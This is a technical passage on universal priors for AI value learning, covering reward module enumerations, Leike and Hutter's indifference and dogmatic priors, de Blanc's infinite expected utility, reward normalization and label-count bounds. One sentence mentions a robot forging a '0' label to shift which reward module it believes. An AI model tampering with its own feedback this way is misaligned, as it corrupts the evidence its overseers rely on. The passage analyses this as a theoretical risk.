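3. But $g(h_m) = 1 - f_m(h_m)$, so $g$ and $f_m$ differ on history $h_m$, which is a contradiction.

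The same proof works for fractional rewards. One can approximate $f_n(h_n)$ to within 1/4 and set $g(h_n)$ to 0 if the approximation is above 1/2 and to 1 otherwise. The two rewards then differ by at least 1/4.

The contradiction disappears if the list also contains partial programs, because the program for $g$ may then run forever on some history and so be partial itself. It also disappears if the list omits some computable functions, since $g$ can be one of them. A machine-readable list must therefore either include partial programs or omit some computable functions.

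A prior with weight $2^{-K}$ on each total computable function and 0 on everything else exists mathematically, but a machine can't use it. In sequence prediction, Leike and Hutter study a mixture that leaves out every program that fails to produce an infinite sequence. For some universal machines, the resulting probabilities are not even limit computable, whereas a program can approximate the unfiltered mixture from below.

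### Four pools that a machine can list

The table compares four practical substitutes for modules that give a reward of 0 or 1. The mixture in the last column is the average reward, weighted by the prior.

| Pool | Computable functions left out | Uncomputable functions let in | What a program can do with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs, with silence as 0 | None | Some | Approximate it from below |
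| Lower semicomputable rewards | None | Some | Approximate it from below |
| Programs with a proof of totality | Those without a proof | None | Compute it, with suitable weights |
| Programs with a time limit | Those that need longer | None | Compute it, with suitable weights |

Assigning a reward of 0 whenever a program never returns anything turns every partial program into a module that has a reward for every history. The pool then contains the halting module, since one program can simulate program number $t$ at step $t$ and return 1 if it halts. But the agent can't tell a program that will never return anything from one that is slow. Suppose that the 90% reliable human says "reward 1" and a program hasn't returned anything yet. Bayes' rule multiplies the program's weight by 0.9 if it eventually returns 1 and by 0.1 if it never returns anything, so the agent's estimate of that weight may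 jump by a factor of nine at any time. The choice of 0 also matters because a program that gets stuck on an unfamiliar history then gives that history the worst possible reward.

Lower semicomputable rewards extend this idea to fractions. We can list them by taking every program that prints a series of numbers, ignoring any number outside the range from 0 to 1, and setting the module's reward to the limit of the highest number so far, starting from 0. Every program produces a lower semicomputable reward this way, and every such reward between 0 and 1 appears on the list. The diagonal argument doesn't apply because the approximation of $1 - f_n(h_n)$ falls as the approximation of $f_n(h_n)$ rises, and a lower semicomputable reward needs an approximation that rises.

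The mixture of this pool is

$$\bar r(h) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(h),$$

where $r_i$ is the $i$-th module and $w_i$ is its weight. The sum is finite because the rewards are bounded, which de Blanc suggests may be the simplest way to make expected utilities converge. A program can approximate $\bar r(h)$ by adding up the current lower bounds of the first module, then the first two, and so on, running each for longer every time. The total never falls and converges to $\bar r(h)$, so the mixture is itself lower semicomputable. This works even with the weights $2^{-K}$, because finding a shorter program can only raise a weight.

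*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the same construction for prediction, which lists all lower semicomputable predictors by enumerating machines and weights each predictor by the complexity of its index. Some of these predictors stop predicting after a finite number of symbols. As Wyeth and Hutter note, no algorithm can identify which ones do, so they have to stay in the mixture.

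However, this pool contains the halting module but not its opposite, which gives reward 1 if program number $t$ runs forever. Learning is also a problem, because the estimates of a posterior probability's numerator and denominator both keep rising as we compute them, so the estimate of their ratio may go up or down. Leike and Hutter show that this happens with the universal prior for sequences, which is lower semicomputable, while its conditional probabilities are only limit computable.

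The most practical loss is that the robot can't be sure which action is better without both lower and upper bounds on their values. Suppose its lower bounds have reached 0.6 for pressing the button and 0.5 for not pressing. The final values might be 0.6 and 0.9, and more computing time can't rule this out. If the robot also knew that not pressing was worth at most 0.55, it could conclude that pressing is better. But if the actions are exactly equal in value, even two-sided bounds never separate them, so the robot has to accept any action within a small margin of the best.

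A list of programs with proofs of totality does provide bounds from both sides. The designer chooses a set of axioms, such as the standard ones for arithmetic, and a machine searches all possible proofs, listing each program that is proved to halt on every history. If the axioms prove only true statements, every program on the list is total. The function $g$ for this list is then computable, but the axioms can't prove that any program computing it is total. Stronger axioms might prove this, but their longer list would have a new $g$.

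Leaving out these modules is a limited loss, because all of them take too long to compute on some histories. Suppose a program computes a module within a time limit, and the axioms prove that a machine can always calculate this limit. A second program that runs the first and returns 0 if time runs out computes the same module and is provably total. A module is therefore missing only if every program for it exceeds every such limit on some histories. For the axioms of arithmetic, these limits include $2^t$, $2^{2^t}$ and a tower of $t$ twos, so no physical machine could use the missing modules on those histories.

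If the $n$-th program on the list has weight $2^{-n}$, the first 20 programs determine the mixture to within a millionth. Weights based only on code length give no such guarantee, because a short program with a long proof may appear very late in the list and still have a large weight. Basing the weights on the combined length of program and proof solves this, but favours programs that are easy to prove total. Proofs also matter in AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length. Wyeth and Hutter mention that a convergence result for it depends on the strength of the proof system.

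A time limit is simpler still. For example, a designer could give every program $1000t^2$ instructions at step $t$ and count a late answer as 0. This makes every program total but excludes modules that need longer. The speed prior, which Leike attributes to Jürgen Schmidhuber, has no cutoff and instead divides each program's weight by its running time.

### Dominance and duplicates

A positive weight is valuable because it limits how much worse the mixture can predict than the right hypothesis. In Leike's definition, a distribution $Q$ dominates a distribution $P$ if some constant $c > 0$ satisfies

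$$Q(x) \ge c\,P(x) \quad \text{for every finite string } x.$$

A mixture dominates each of its components, meaning that it gives any data at least the component's weight times the probability the component gives, because the mixture's probability is a sum of non-negative terms that includes this product. In the button example, module B has a prior of 8/41, so the mixture gives any series of labels $x$ at least 8/41 of the probability that B gives it. If we measure a hypothesis's error as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the labels, the mixture's total error exceeds B's by at most $\log_2(41/8)$, or about 2.4 bits, however many labels there are. For a component with weight $2^{-K}$, the limit is $K$ bits.

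The mixture of rewards also has the dominance property, since $\bar r(h) \ge w_i\, r_i(h)$, but dominance guarantees much less here because the other modules can still reverse the right module's ranking of two actions. It helps the agent choose well only after labels have moved enough weight to the right module.

Every computable module has infinitely many programs, because redundant lines can always be added to a program. No general test can remove these duplicates, but they do no harm. If B has two 6-bit programs instead of one 5-bit program, its total weight is still $2^{-6} + 2^{-6} = 2^{-5}$. Both programs return the same rewards, so updating on a label multiplies both weights by the same factor. The total weight of all duplicates is finite because the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.

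Duplicate programs can change the prior slightly by favouring a function that many short programs compute. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes two ways to build a universal mixture over environments. One gives each environment a weight of $2^{-K}$, and the other feeds random bits to a universal machine, which counts every program. Leike and Hutter call the two equivalent but not necessarily equal. For strings, Lattimore and Hutter note that the difference is almost always very small, because few short programs print the same string.

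### Dependence on the universal machine

Code lengths depend on the language. If a second universal machine can run the first machine's programs after reading an interpreter of $c$ bits, every function's complexity is at most $c$ bits higher on the second machine than on the first. If the first machine can also run the second's programs through an interpreter, the two machines' weights for any function differ by at most a constant factor, which is the same for every function but can be huge. Even a very short interpreter of 100 bits allows a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

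Labels can overcome even this factor fairly quickly. Suppose the wrong machine makes the right module $2^{100}$ times less likely than a rival. On histories where the two disagree, each correct label multiplies the right module's odds against the rival by nine, and each incorrect label divides them by nine. Since $9^{32}$ is greater than $2^{100}$, the right module becomes more likely than the rival once the correct labels outnumber the incorrect ones by 32 on these histories. Lattimore and Hutter similarly say that the choice of machine can matter a lot for short strings, but that for natural machines its effects disappear in problems with more than about a thousand inputs.

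### Bad priors for agents that act

This reassuring result depends on the labels arriving. Leike and Hutter show that an agent whose actions determine its evidence may never recover from a bad prior. They study AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1 and a prior that gives positive weight to every lower semicomputable environment. When an agent only predicts a computable sequence, changing the universal machine changes the bound on the number of errors by only a constant, but they prove that AIXI's behaviour has no comparable guarantee.

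Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" is for an agent that lives for $m$ steps and has two actions. It comes from a universal machine that treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the simulated environment. All masks have equal weight, so averaging over them gives the percepts the same probabilities whatever the agent does, which makes every policy optimal. They call this machine unnatural, since its shortest program has more than $m$ bits, and the theorem no longer applies if the agent lives longer and the machine stays the same.

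The "dogmatic prior" makes the agent follow a policy $\pi$, which can be any computable policy. It adds an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\nu$ has 99% of the weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so this share never changes. Deviating is worth at most 0.0099, because it can earn a reward only if $\nu$ is wrong. The agent therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as the value of doing so under $\xi$ is above 0.01, and never learns that deviating would have been safe.

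Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. Yet the dogmatic machine needs an interpreter of at most $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ bits to run programs for the ordinary machine, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A small difference between machines can therefore permanently harm an agent that acts, while a passive learner soon recovers from a difference of 100 bits.

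Both constructions also work for reward modules if the labels cover only histories that the robot has produced. In the dogmatic prior, each module $r$ has a twin that gives the same reward as $r$ while the robot follows $\pi$ and 0 from then on if it deviates. The twin is computable if $r$ and $\pi$ are. Its program normally has to include code for $\pi$, which would keep its weight low, but a badly chosen machine could give the twins 99% of the total weight. Labels on histories that follow $\pi$ can't distinguish a module from its twin, so under such a prior the robot will follow $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward for doing so, even if it knows its environment perfectly.

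To produce the indifference prior, the machine applies a random mask to the entire log before a module reads it. Every computable module still has positive weight, because the mask may be all zeros. But each new log entry is masked by a bit that earlier labels provide no evidence about, so the expected reward is the same whether or not the robot presses the button. For the first $m$ steps, this universal prior guides the robot no better than a fair coin flipped for each history.

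Unlike AIXI, a value learner can receive labels on histories that haven't happened. Suppose that a module's twin starts out 99 times as likely as the module. The human describes three histories in which the robot deviates from $\pi$, and labels each with reward 1. If the module assigns reward 1 to all three, the odds in favour of the twin fall from 99 to $99/9^3$, or about 0.14. The human may have to volunteer these labels, because asking for them is itself a deviation if $\pi$ doesn't include it.

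Narrow evidence can mislead a learner with a reasonable prior too. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of sixteen strings of four bits, each labelled with its first bit. A learner that sees labels only for the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that every label is 0 and mislabel the other eight. If a coin toss decides whether it sees each label, it will very likely find the right rule.

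A natural universal machine would remove some of the arbitrariness, but nobody has found a way to identify one. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined moving at random between machines, with moves more likely when the interpreter is shorter. The long-run share of time spent on each machine would have given it a natural weight, but Müller found that no stable distribution exists. One could instead require short interpreters to and from a reference machine, but then someone has to choose that machine. In practice, a designer would probably use an ordinary programming language, reasoning that nobody created it with the robot's policy in mind.

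## Why rewards must be bounded and put on a common scale

An agent whose prior gives every hypothesis a positive weight may still be unable to choose, because its average utility over infinitely many hypotheses can be infinite. This happens when the utilities grow faster than the weights shrink. In 2009, de Blanc proved that a very broad class of unbounded utility functions has this problem when an agent considers all computable environments. A value learner also averages over reward functions, which can cause the same problem in a second way.

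### When expected utility is infinite

Suppose somebody else controls the button and the robot only watches the log. Let the utility of a log be the number of steps before the first press, or 0 if there is no press. Every log then has a finite utility, but no upper limit holds for all logs.

De Blanc's theorem makes one assumption about the agent's beliefs and one about its utility function. The agent must give every computable environment a positive probability, and some program must calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's code. The probabilities need not be computable. The usual weights of $2^{-K}$ qualify, because an environment whose code has $n$ bits has a weight of at least $2^{-n}$.

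The utility function must be "computably unbounded from above". This means some program can read the start of a log and return a lower bound on the utility that holds however the log continues. The program may run forever on some inputs, but it must return arbitrarily large bounds on others. For the button utility, the program reads until it finds a press and returns the number of entries before it.

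Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. It is infinite for the button utility, which is never negative. If a utility function is also computably unbounded from below, its expectation is undefined. In either case, the agent can't use expected utility to compare policies.

With finitely many possible percepts, all computable utility functions are bounded, so the theorem applies only to uncomputable ones, such as the button utility, which is discontinuous at the log with no presses. With infinitely many possible percepts, the theorem also applies to some computable ones. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), considers environments that receive a number and return a number, and concludes that expected utilities converge for a computable utility function if and only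 if that function is bounded.

### How the proof works

With weights of $2^{-K}$, a simple family of environments is enough to make the expected utility diverge. Environment $E_N$ outputs $N$ zeros and then a press, whatever the agent does, so its utility is $N$. Its program is short whenever $N$ has a short description. For example, a simple code can specify $2^{100}$ by giving the exponent in 13 bits. Ignoring the fixed overhead for the rest of the program, this environment adds $2^{100} \times 2^{-13} = 2^{87}$ to the expected utility. For $2^{1000}$, the exponent takes 19 bits and the contribution is $2^{981}$. The contributions grow without limit, so their sum is infinite.

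A prior whose weights fall faster could make the contributions of this family finite. De Blanc's proof therefore uses utilities that outgrow any computable decline:

1. List all programs, and let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs outputs.
2. $B$ exceeds every computable function $f$ infinitely often. If it didn't, some constant $c$ would make $f(n) + c$ larger than $B(n)$ for every $n$. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own place in the list, so some program, at place $m$, outputs $f(m) + c$. But then $B(m)$ is at least $f(m) + c$, which is a contradiction.
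3. Turn each program $k$ into an environment $G(k)$ that runs program $k$ to get a number, searches for percepts that guarantee at least that much utility, and shows them to the agent. A machine can write the code of $G(k)$ and calculate a lower bound on its probability.
4. Take the reciprocals of these lower bounds for the first $j$ programs. The largest reciprocal is a computable function of $j$, so $B(j)$ exceeds it infinitely often. Whenever this happens, the program that outputs $B(j)$ gives an environment with a utility of at least $B(j)$ and a probability of at least $1/B(j)$. This environment adds at least 1 to the expected utility, and infinitely many such contributions have an infinite sum.

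The agent's policy doesn't affect the proof, because these environments ignore its actions. More observations don't help either. Even after a thousand zeros, infinitely many of the environments begin with those zeros, and Bayes' rule can't lower the probability of an environment that predicted the history with certainty. For the button utility, the problem ends only when a press fixes the utility.

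### De Blanc's four ways out

The simplest remedy is to use a bounded utility function, such as $n/(n+1)$ instead of $n$ for a press after $n$ steps. This keeps the order of the logs but changes the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the agent can have either a press after 10 steps for certain, or a fair coin toss between a press after 100 steps and no press. Under the original utility function, the coin toss has an expected utility of 50 and the certain press has 10. Under the bounded one, they have about 0.50 and 0.91, so the agent should switch to the certain press.

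A small range of rewards doesn't necessarily limit what the agent can learn. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that rewards of only 0 and 1 are enough in many situations but can't carry the necessary information in others.

A designer could also consider only a finite list of environments, which always gives a finite expectation but may leave out the real environment. Another option is to keep all environments and divide the weight of each by the number of instructions its program runs before the first press. $E_N$ needs at least $N$ instructions to show $N$ zeros, so the division cancels its utility of $N$. The theorem no longer applies because no program can calculate a lower bound on these weights. But the division doesn't work if the utility is a number contained in the first percept, because a program can print a thousand-digit number in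 far fewer steps than the number's value.

The theorem also doesn't apply if the utility depends on something other than percepts, though de Blanc thinks his argument might extend to such cases. The argument probably extends to a utility function that counts the happy people in a world model, since a short program can describe a world with $2^{100}$ of them.

The last option is an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percepts, which is unbounded but which he says has a finite expectation under any policy. The search in step 3 fails for this function because no program can find percepts that are guaranteed to be very complex. Such a program would itself be a short description of them.

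This example depends on the prior. In de Blanc's sample prior, the $i$-th program has a weight proportional to $2^{-i}$. If the list starts with the shortest programs, that program has only about $\log_2 i$ bits, so complexity grows much more slowly than the weights fall. But with weights of $2^{-K}$, $E_N$ has a complexity of about $K(N)$ and a weight of about $2^{-K(N)}$. Tadaki (2008) proved in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* that the sum of $K(N)\,2^{-K(N)}$ is infinite. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that expected complexity is close to entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability, when the distribution is computable. The universal prior isn't computable, and Tadaki showed that its entropy is infinite.

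### Bounded modules with an infinite average

De Blanc's theorem concerns one utility function and many environments. A similar problem arises with many reward modules even if the environment is known and each module is bounded. The following argument adapts his proof but is not a result from his papers.

Let module $n$ pay $n$ if the latest log entry is a press and 0 otherwise. Its program consists of the code for module A, a description of $n$ and an instruction to multiply, so its complexity is at most $K(n) + c$ for some constant $c$. The expected reward for a press, averaged over these modules alone, is at least

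$$\sum_{n} n\, 2^{-K(n)-c} = \infty,$$

because the terms for $n = 2^k$ grow without limit, just as they did for $E_N$. A matching family pays $n$ for not pressing, so both actions have an infinite expected reward. If the pool also contains modules that pay $-n$, the averages are undefined.

The weighted sum of rewards can remain infinite even if the human labels logs with exact rewards. Her labels can rule out every module that gives a reward of a million for a press on the labelled logs. But for each $n$, the pool also contains a module that matches all her labels and gives a reward of $n$ for a press on any log longer than the labelled ones. These modules fit the labels equally well, so Bayes' rule multiplies all their weights by the same factor and the sum remains infinite.

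The average is also infinite when the modules' maximum reward grows slowly with the length of their code, even if the maximum is only the logarithm of the length. This follows from Tadaki's theorem, which covers amounts that grow with complexity at any computable rate, however slow, provided that they eventually grow more slowly than the weights fall. If the sum of these amounts multiplied by their weights were finite, the products would form a prior that a program can approximate from below, and they would exceed $2^{-K}$ by an ever larger factor. This is impossible because the universal prior dominates all such priors. A designer who wants to keep the $2^{-K}$ weights should therefore set a common upper and lower limit on reward for all modules.

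### Three ways to set a common scale

Common limits on rewards keep the average finite but don't determine how much each module should count. An agent with only one utility function makes the same decisions if we double all its utilities or add 5 to them. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a LessWrong post, points out that when an agent uses a weighted average of several functions, adding a constant to one of them doesn't change its decisions, but multiplying that function by a constant usually does.

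Even adding a constant to one module's rewards is harmless only if the robot can't influence which module it ends up believing. In the earlier example, forging a "0" label raised the probability of module A from 78% to 94%. Adding 10 to every reward from A would make this forgery worth an extra 1.64, more than any real reward at stake.

A designer could accept all modules with rewards between 0 and 1 and leave their scales unchanged. She could instead divide each module's rewards by their range (the highest minus the lowest) or by their standard deviation, which measures their typical distance from the average. Suppose a robot will press one of ten buttons. Module D gives a reward of 1 for buttons 1 to 5 and 0 for the rest. Module E gives 0 for button 1, 0.4 for button 10 and 0.2 for the others. One day only buttons 5 and 10 work. D gives a higher reward for button 5, and E gives a higher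 reward for button 10.

| Scale | Difference in D | Difference in E | Press button 5 if D's probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, within 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Divided by range | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Divided by standard deviation | 2 | 2.24 | 53% |

If D has a probability of 25%, the robot should press button 5 with the original scale and button 10 with the other two. At 40%, it should press button 10 only with the standard deviation scale.

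Philosophers who study uncertainty between moral theories face the same choice. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equally probable theories should have "equal say", and that dividing each theory's values by their range violates this. In its example, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. After division by range, one lie is as bad under the second theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is under the first, so Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer even to save her family. Modules that output only 0 or 1, such as A, B and C, have the same advantage as the theory that forbids lying, because any two of their rewards that differ at all differ by the full range.

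The article tentatively favours the standard deviation. One of its arguments treats a theory's values for $n$ options as a point in $n$-dimensional space and measures the theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory that values all options equally. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation. But if distance is the largest difference in any single option, it is proportional to the range, so the argument depends on the choice of distance.

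The standard deviation also depends on how we count the options. Adding ten copies of button 5 would raise the last threshold in the table from 53% to 58% without changing the others. Instead of counting options, a designer can choose a probability distribution over them, but that choice is also disputable. *Statistical normalization methods* recommends the agent's original prior, because a scale that changed as the agent learned could make it choose an option it knows it will regret. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* describes a similar problem with comparing each utility function's best policy to a random one, since it is unclear what "random" means.

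If we calculated the range or standard deviation from the two working buttons alone, the difference between the buttons' rewards would be the same size in D and E, and the robot would follow the more probable module. Scaling rewards this way treats every decision as equally important under every module and can produce cycles. Suppose three equally likely modules rank buttons 1, 2 and 3 in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. If the robot were offered two buttons at a time, it would choose 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1.

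One argument against rescaling is that the robot loses evidence about scale when the human's labels give reward amounts. For example, a label of 0.4 for button 10 supports E over a module that assigns 2.5 times E's reward to every button, but dividing by range makes the two modules identical.

### Scales that a program can compute

A program can easily keep rewards between 0 and 1 by replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The range of rewards a function actually gives is harder to compute because it depends on all possible histories.

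For a computable utility function with finitely many actions and percepts, a program can approximate the range to any precision by checking every initial part of a history up to the common horizon for that precision. *Computable Ergodic Optimisation* (2026) gives the general theory behind such searches. Trying more cases approximates the maximum from below, while a finite set of bounds that covers all cases approximates it from above.

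Step rewards have no such horizon, because a module may give its highest reward arbitrarily late. A program can then approximate the highest reward only from below, in line with a result in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021). *Computable Operations on Compact Subsets of Metric Spaces* (2017) cites Ernst Specker's example of a computable, increasing sequence of fractions whose limit is not computable. A module that gives the $t$-th fraction as its reward at step $t$ has computable rewards but an uncomputable range. A designer can avoid this problem by normalizing the discounted sum of rewards instead, because that sum has a horizon.

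Modules that give the same reward on every history have a range of 0, so we can't divide their rewards by it. *Statistical normalization methods* leaves theories with a range of 0 unchanged, since they don't affect any decision. But no program can tell, for every module, whether its range is 0. For example, if a module gives a reward of 1 from the step at which program $p$ halts and 0 before then, its range is 0 exactly when $p$ runs forever. Dividing by the range or by 0.001, whichever is larger, is computable, but gives less weight to modules with a range below 0.001.

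Standard deviations are computable if the probability distribution over histories is, but dividing by them can make the average utility infinite again. Let utility function $n$ be 1 if the first $n$ log entries are all 0, and 0 otherwise. If each entry is a fair coin toss, the function's standard deviation is about $2^{-n/2}$, so dividing by it raises the utility of an all-zero log to about $2^{n/2}$. The weights on the utility functions fall no faster than a constant times $1/n^2$, so the average utility of this log is infinite, and the log has a positive probability under the universal prior. Other computable distributions have the same problem, because a program can construct a very improbable log by repeatedly choosing an entry with a probability of at most 0.6.

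The average stays finite if the standard deviations come from the agent's own beliefs about histories. A function with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has an average absolute value of at most 1, so the pool's expected utility can't exceed its total weight. But these standard deviations are hard to compute under the universal prior. Wyeth and Hutter show that a program can approximate expected utilities from below if the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, and if the agent assumes the worst whenever a hypothesis stops predicting. The squared standard deviation equals the average squared utility minus the square of the average utility. The difference between two approximations from below can rise or fall as they improve, so this method makes the standard deviation only limit computable. Dividing discounted utilities by their range, with a minimum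 divisor, keeps the average finite and the scale computable, but still gives two-valued modules the advantage that *Statistical normalization methods* criticizes.

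## How much labelled evidence it takes to find the right reward function

If rewards are 0 or 1 and all labels are correct, an ideal learner whose prior gives the right reward function a weight of $w$ makes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ wrong predictions, however many histories it sees. Under the universal prior, this is about one mistake for each bit of the function's shortest program. The result assumes that a human tells the learner each history's reward after the learner predicts it, which is far more direct evidence than the human's behaviour. The learner must also weigh infinitely many programs at once, which no computer can do for all computable reward functions.

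### One mistake per bit

For each new history, the learner compares the total weight of the modules that return 1 with that of the modules that return 0, and predicts the reward with the larger total. When the human gives the correct label, the learner discards every module that returned the other reward.

1. At the start, the weights add up to at most 1.
2. If a prediction is wrong, the modules that returned the wrong reward had at least half of the remaining weight. Discarding them leaves at most half.
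3. After $m$ mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most $2^{-m}$.
4. The learner never discards the right module, so the remaining weight is always at least $w$.
5. Hence $w \le 2^{-m}$, which means that $m \le \log_2(1/w)$.

The halving algorithm makes at most 40 mistakes if the correct module has a 40-bit program, and at most 9 if it is one of 1,000 equally likely modules. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) credits the algorithm to Barzdin (1972) and Littlestone (1988), and gives its running time as the main drawback.

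Guessing at random, with the current probabilities of the two rewards, gives a slightly better bound. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the learner gave to the $t$-th label before seeing it. With exact labels, $p_t$ is the fraction of the weight that survives the label, so the product of all the $p_t$ is never below $w$. Since $1 - p \le \ln(1/p)$, the expected number of mistakes is

$$\sum_t (1 - p_t) \le \sum_t \ln\frac{1}{p_t} \le \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

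For a 40-bit program, the bound is about 28. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) note in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that Solomonoff's predictor has the same bound on computable sequences, up to a constant.

A learner that makes few mistakes may still need many labels. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely modules, and module $n$ gives a reward of 1 for history $h_n$ and 0 for everything else. The learner predicts 0 until it comes to the rewarded history, where it makes its only mistake. But it may have to see 999 labels before it can identify the module, and a robot can get the reward only by finding that history. The bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. A module can agree with module A from the button example for a million steps and then differ from it, and no label before then would distinguish the two.

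The human can reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which histories to label. If there is always a history on which half of the remaining modules return 1, ten labels are enough to find the right module among 1,000. Nine labels can't always be enough, because they have only 512 possible combinations.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

If the human is right 90% of the time, a label can't eliminate a module. It only shifts the odds between modules that disagree, by a factor of nine in favour of those that match it. Measured in bits, the right module's average gain over a rival is

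$$0.9 \log_2 9 - 0.1 \log_2 9 = 0.8 \times 3.17 \approx 2.5.$$

If the right module's program is 20 bits longer than a rival's, it takes about eight such labels on average to make up the difference. But after eight labels, the right module is ahead only if all eight were correct, which has a 43% chance. After 13 labels, it is ahead if no more than three were incorrect, which has a 97% chance.

| Accuracy of the labels | Average gain per label | Labels to make up 20 bits |
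|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.12 bits | 171 |
| 75% | 0.79 bits | 25 |
| 90% | 2.5 bits | 8 |
| 99% | 6.5 bits | 3 |

The calculation assumes that the human's mistakes are independent of each other. If she always misjudges one kind of history, her labels will favour a module that reproduces her mistake.

This comparison involves only two modules, but the right module has infinitely many rivals, and some of them will match the incorrect labels by luck. Ray Solomonoff found a bound that covers all of them, which *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) traces to his 1978 work. Let $P_n$ be the true probability that the $n$-th item of a sequence is 0, given the items before it, and let $M_n$ be the probability that the universal mixture gives. If a program of $k$ bits computes the true probabilities, then in Bauwens and Kuznetsov's statement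 of the result,

$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (P_n - M_n)^2 \le k \ln \sqrt{2} + O(1).$$

The proof for a mixture of reward modules compares the probability that the right module gives to all the labels with the probability that the mixture gives to them. Because the mixture dominates the module, the expected logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second is at most $\ln(1/w)$. By Pinsker's inequality, each label contributes at least $2(P_n - M_n)^2$ to this expectation. The expected sum of $(P_n - M_n)^2$ over all labels is therefore at most $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1/w)$, or about 13.9 for a 40-bit module.

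With labels that are 90% accurate, the mixture ranks the wrong reward above the right one only if it gives the right one a probability of at most 50% instead of 90%. Its error is then at least 0.4, which adds at least $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to the sum. The expected number of times this happens is therefore at most $13.9/0.16$, or fewer than 87, however many labels there are. A related result, which Leike and Hutter cite, bounds the errors in predicting the noisy labels themselves. If a predictor that uses the true probabilities would make $E$ errors, Solomonoff's makes at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$.

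### Histories that follow no rule

Solomonoff's predictor forecasts a whole sequence, so if the sequence alternates between histories and their labels, it forecasts the histories too, and $k$ has to account for the program that generates them. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule for doing this is simple, but any realistic probability distribution over films might be very complex, and the ordinary bound grows with the complexity of both the rule and the distribution.

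The histories may not even come from a computable process. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that one version of Solomonoff's predictor can then fail to learn very simple patterns, such as every second bit repeating the one before it. In this version, the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any computable pattern within an otherwise unstructured sequence.

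Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that, for any $k$-bit labelling program that runs within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of the rescaled predictor's squared errors is at most a polynomial in $k$. The sum of the unsquared errors has no such bound, even if every label is 0. For arbitrarily large $N$, there are $N$ inputs on which the errors add up to at least a constant times $\log N / (\log\log N)^2$.

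A value learner can avoid this difficulty by keeping its beliefs about rewards separate from its beliefs about the world. A reward module assigns rewards to histories without predicting which histories will occur, so the mistake bound and the figure of 13.9 above hold for any series of histories, even one that an adversary chooses. Bauwens and Kuznetsov likewise note that the sum of errors stays bounded if the predictor takes the inputs as given.

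Another solution keeps the single predictor and gives its programs a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about what other programs with the same oracle will output, and it answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Kusum (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that such a predictor learns every computable labelling rule, exact or noisy, whatever process generates the inputs. If the rule's program has $K$ bits, the expected sum of squared errors is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(K + C)\ln 2$ for a constant $C$. This is Solomonoff's bound without the bits needed to describe the inputs.

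### Labels on a random sample

We can calculate how many labels are enough if a fixed distribution generates the histories independently, the labels are exact, and the learner picks the module with the largest weight among those that fit all $n$ labels. We want this module to be wrong on at most a fraction $e$ of histories from the same distribution, and we accept a probability $d$ that an unrepresentative sample makes it wrong on more.

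A module that is wrong on more than a fraction $x$ of histories fits all $n$ labels with a probability of at most $(1-x)^n$, which is at most $e^{-xn}$ (here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms). For a module of weight $v$, choose

$$x = \frac{\ln(1/v) + \ln(1/d)}{n},$$

so that this probability is at most $v \cdot d$. Adding up over all modules gives at most $d$, because the weights add up to at most 1. With a probability of at least $1-d$, every module that fits the labels is therefore wrong on at most its own fraction $x$. The learner's choice has a weight of at least $w$, since the right module also fits the labels. Its error is then at most $e$ if the number of labels is at least

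$$n = \frac{\ln(1/w) + \ln(1/d)}{e}.$$

When the permitted error $e$ and the chance of failure $d$ are both 0.05, finding a 40-bit program takes 615 labels, and finding one of 1,000 equally likely modules takes 199. Halving the permitted error doubles these numbers, but making the chance of failure ten times smaller adds only about 46 labels to each.

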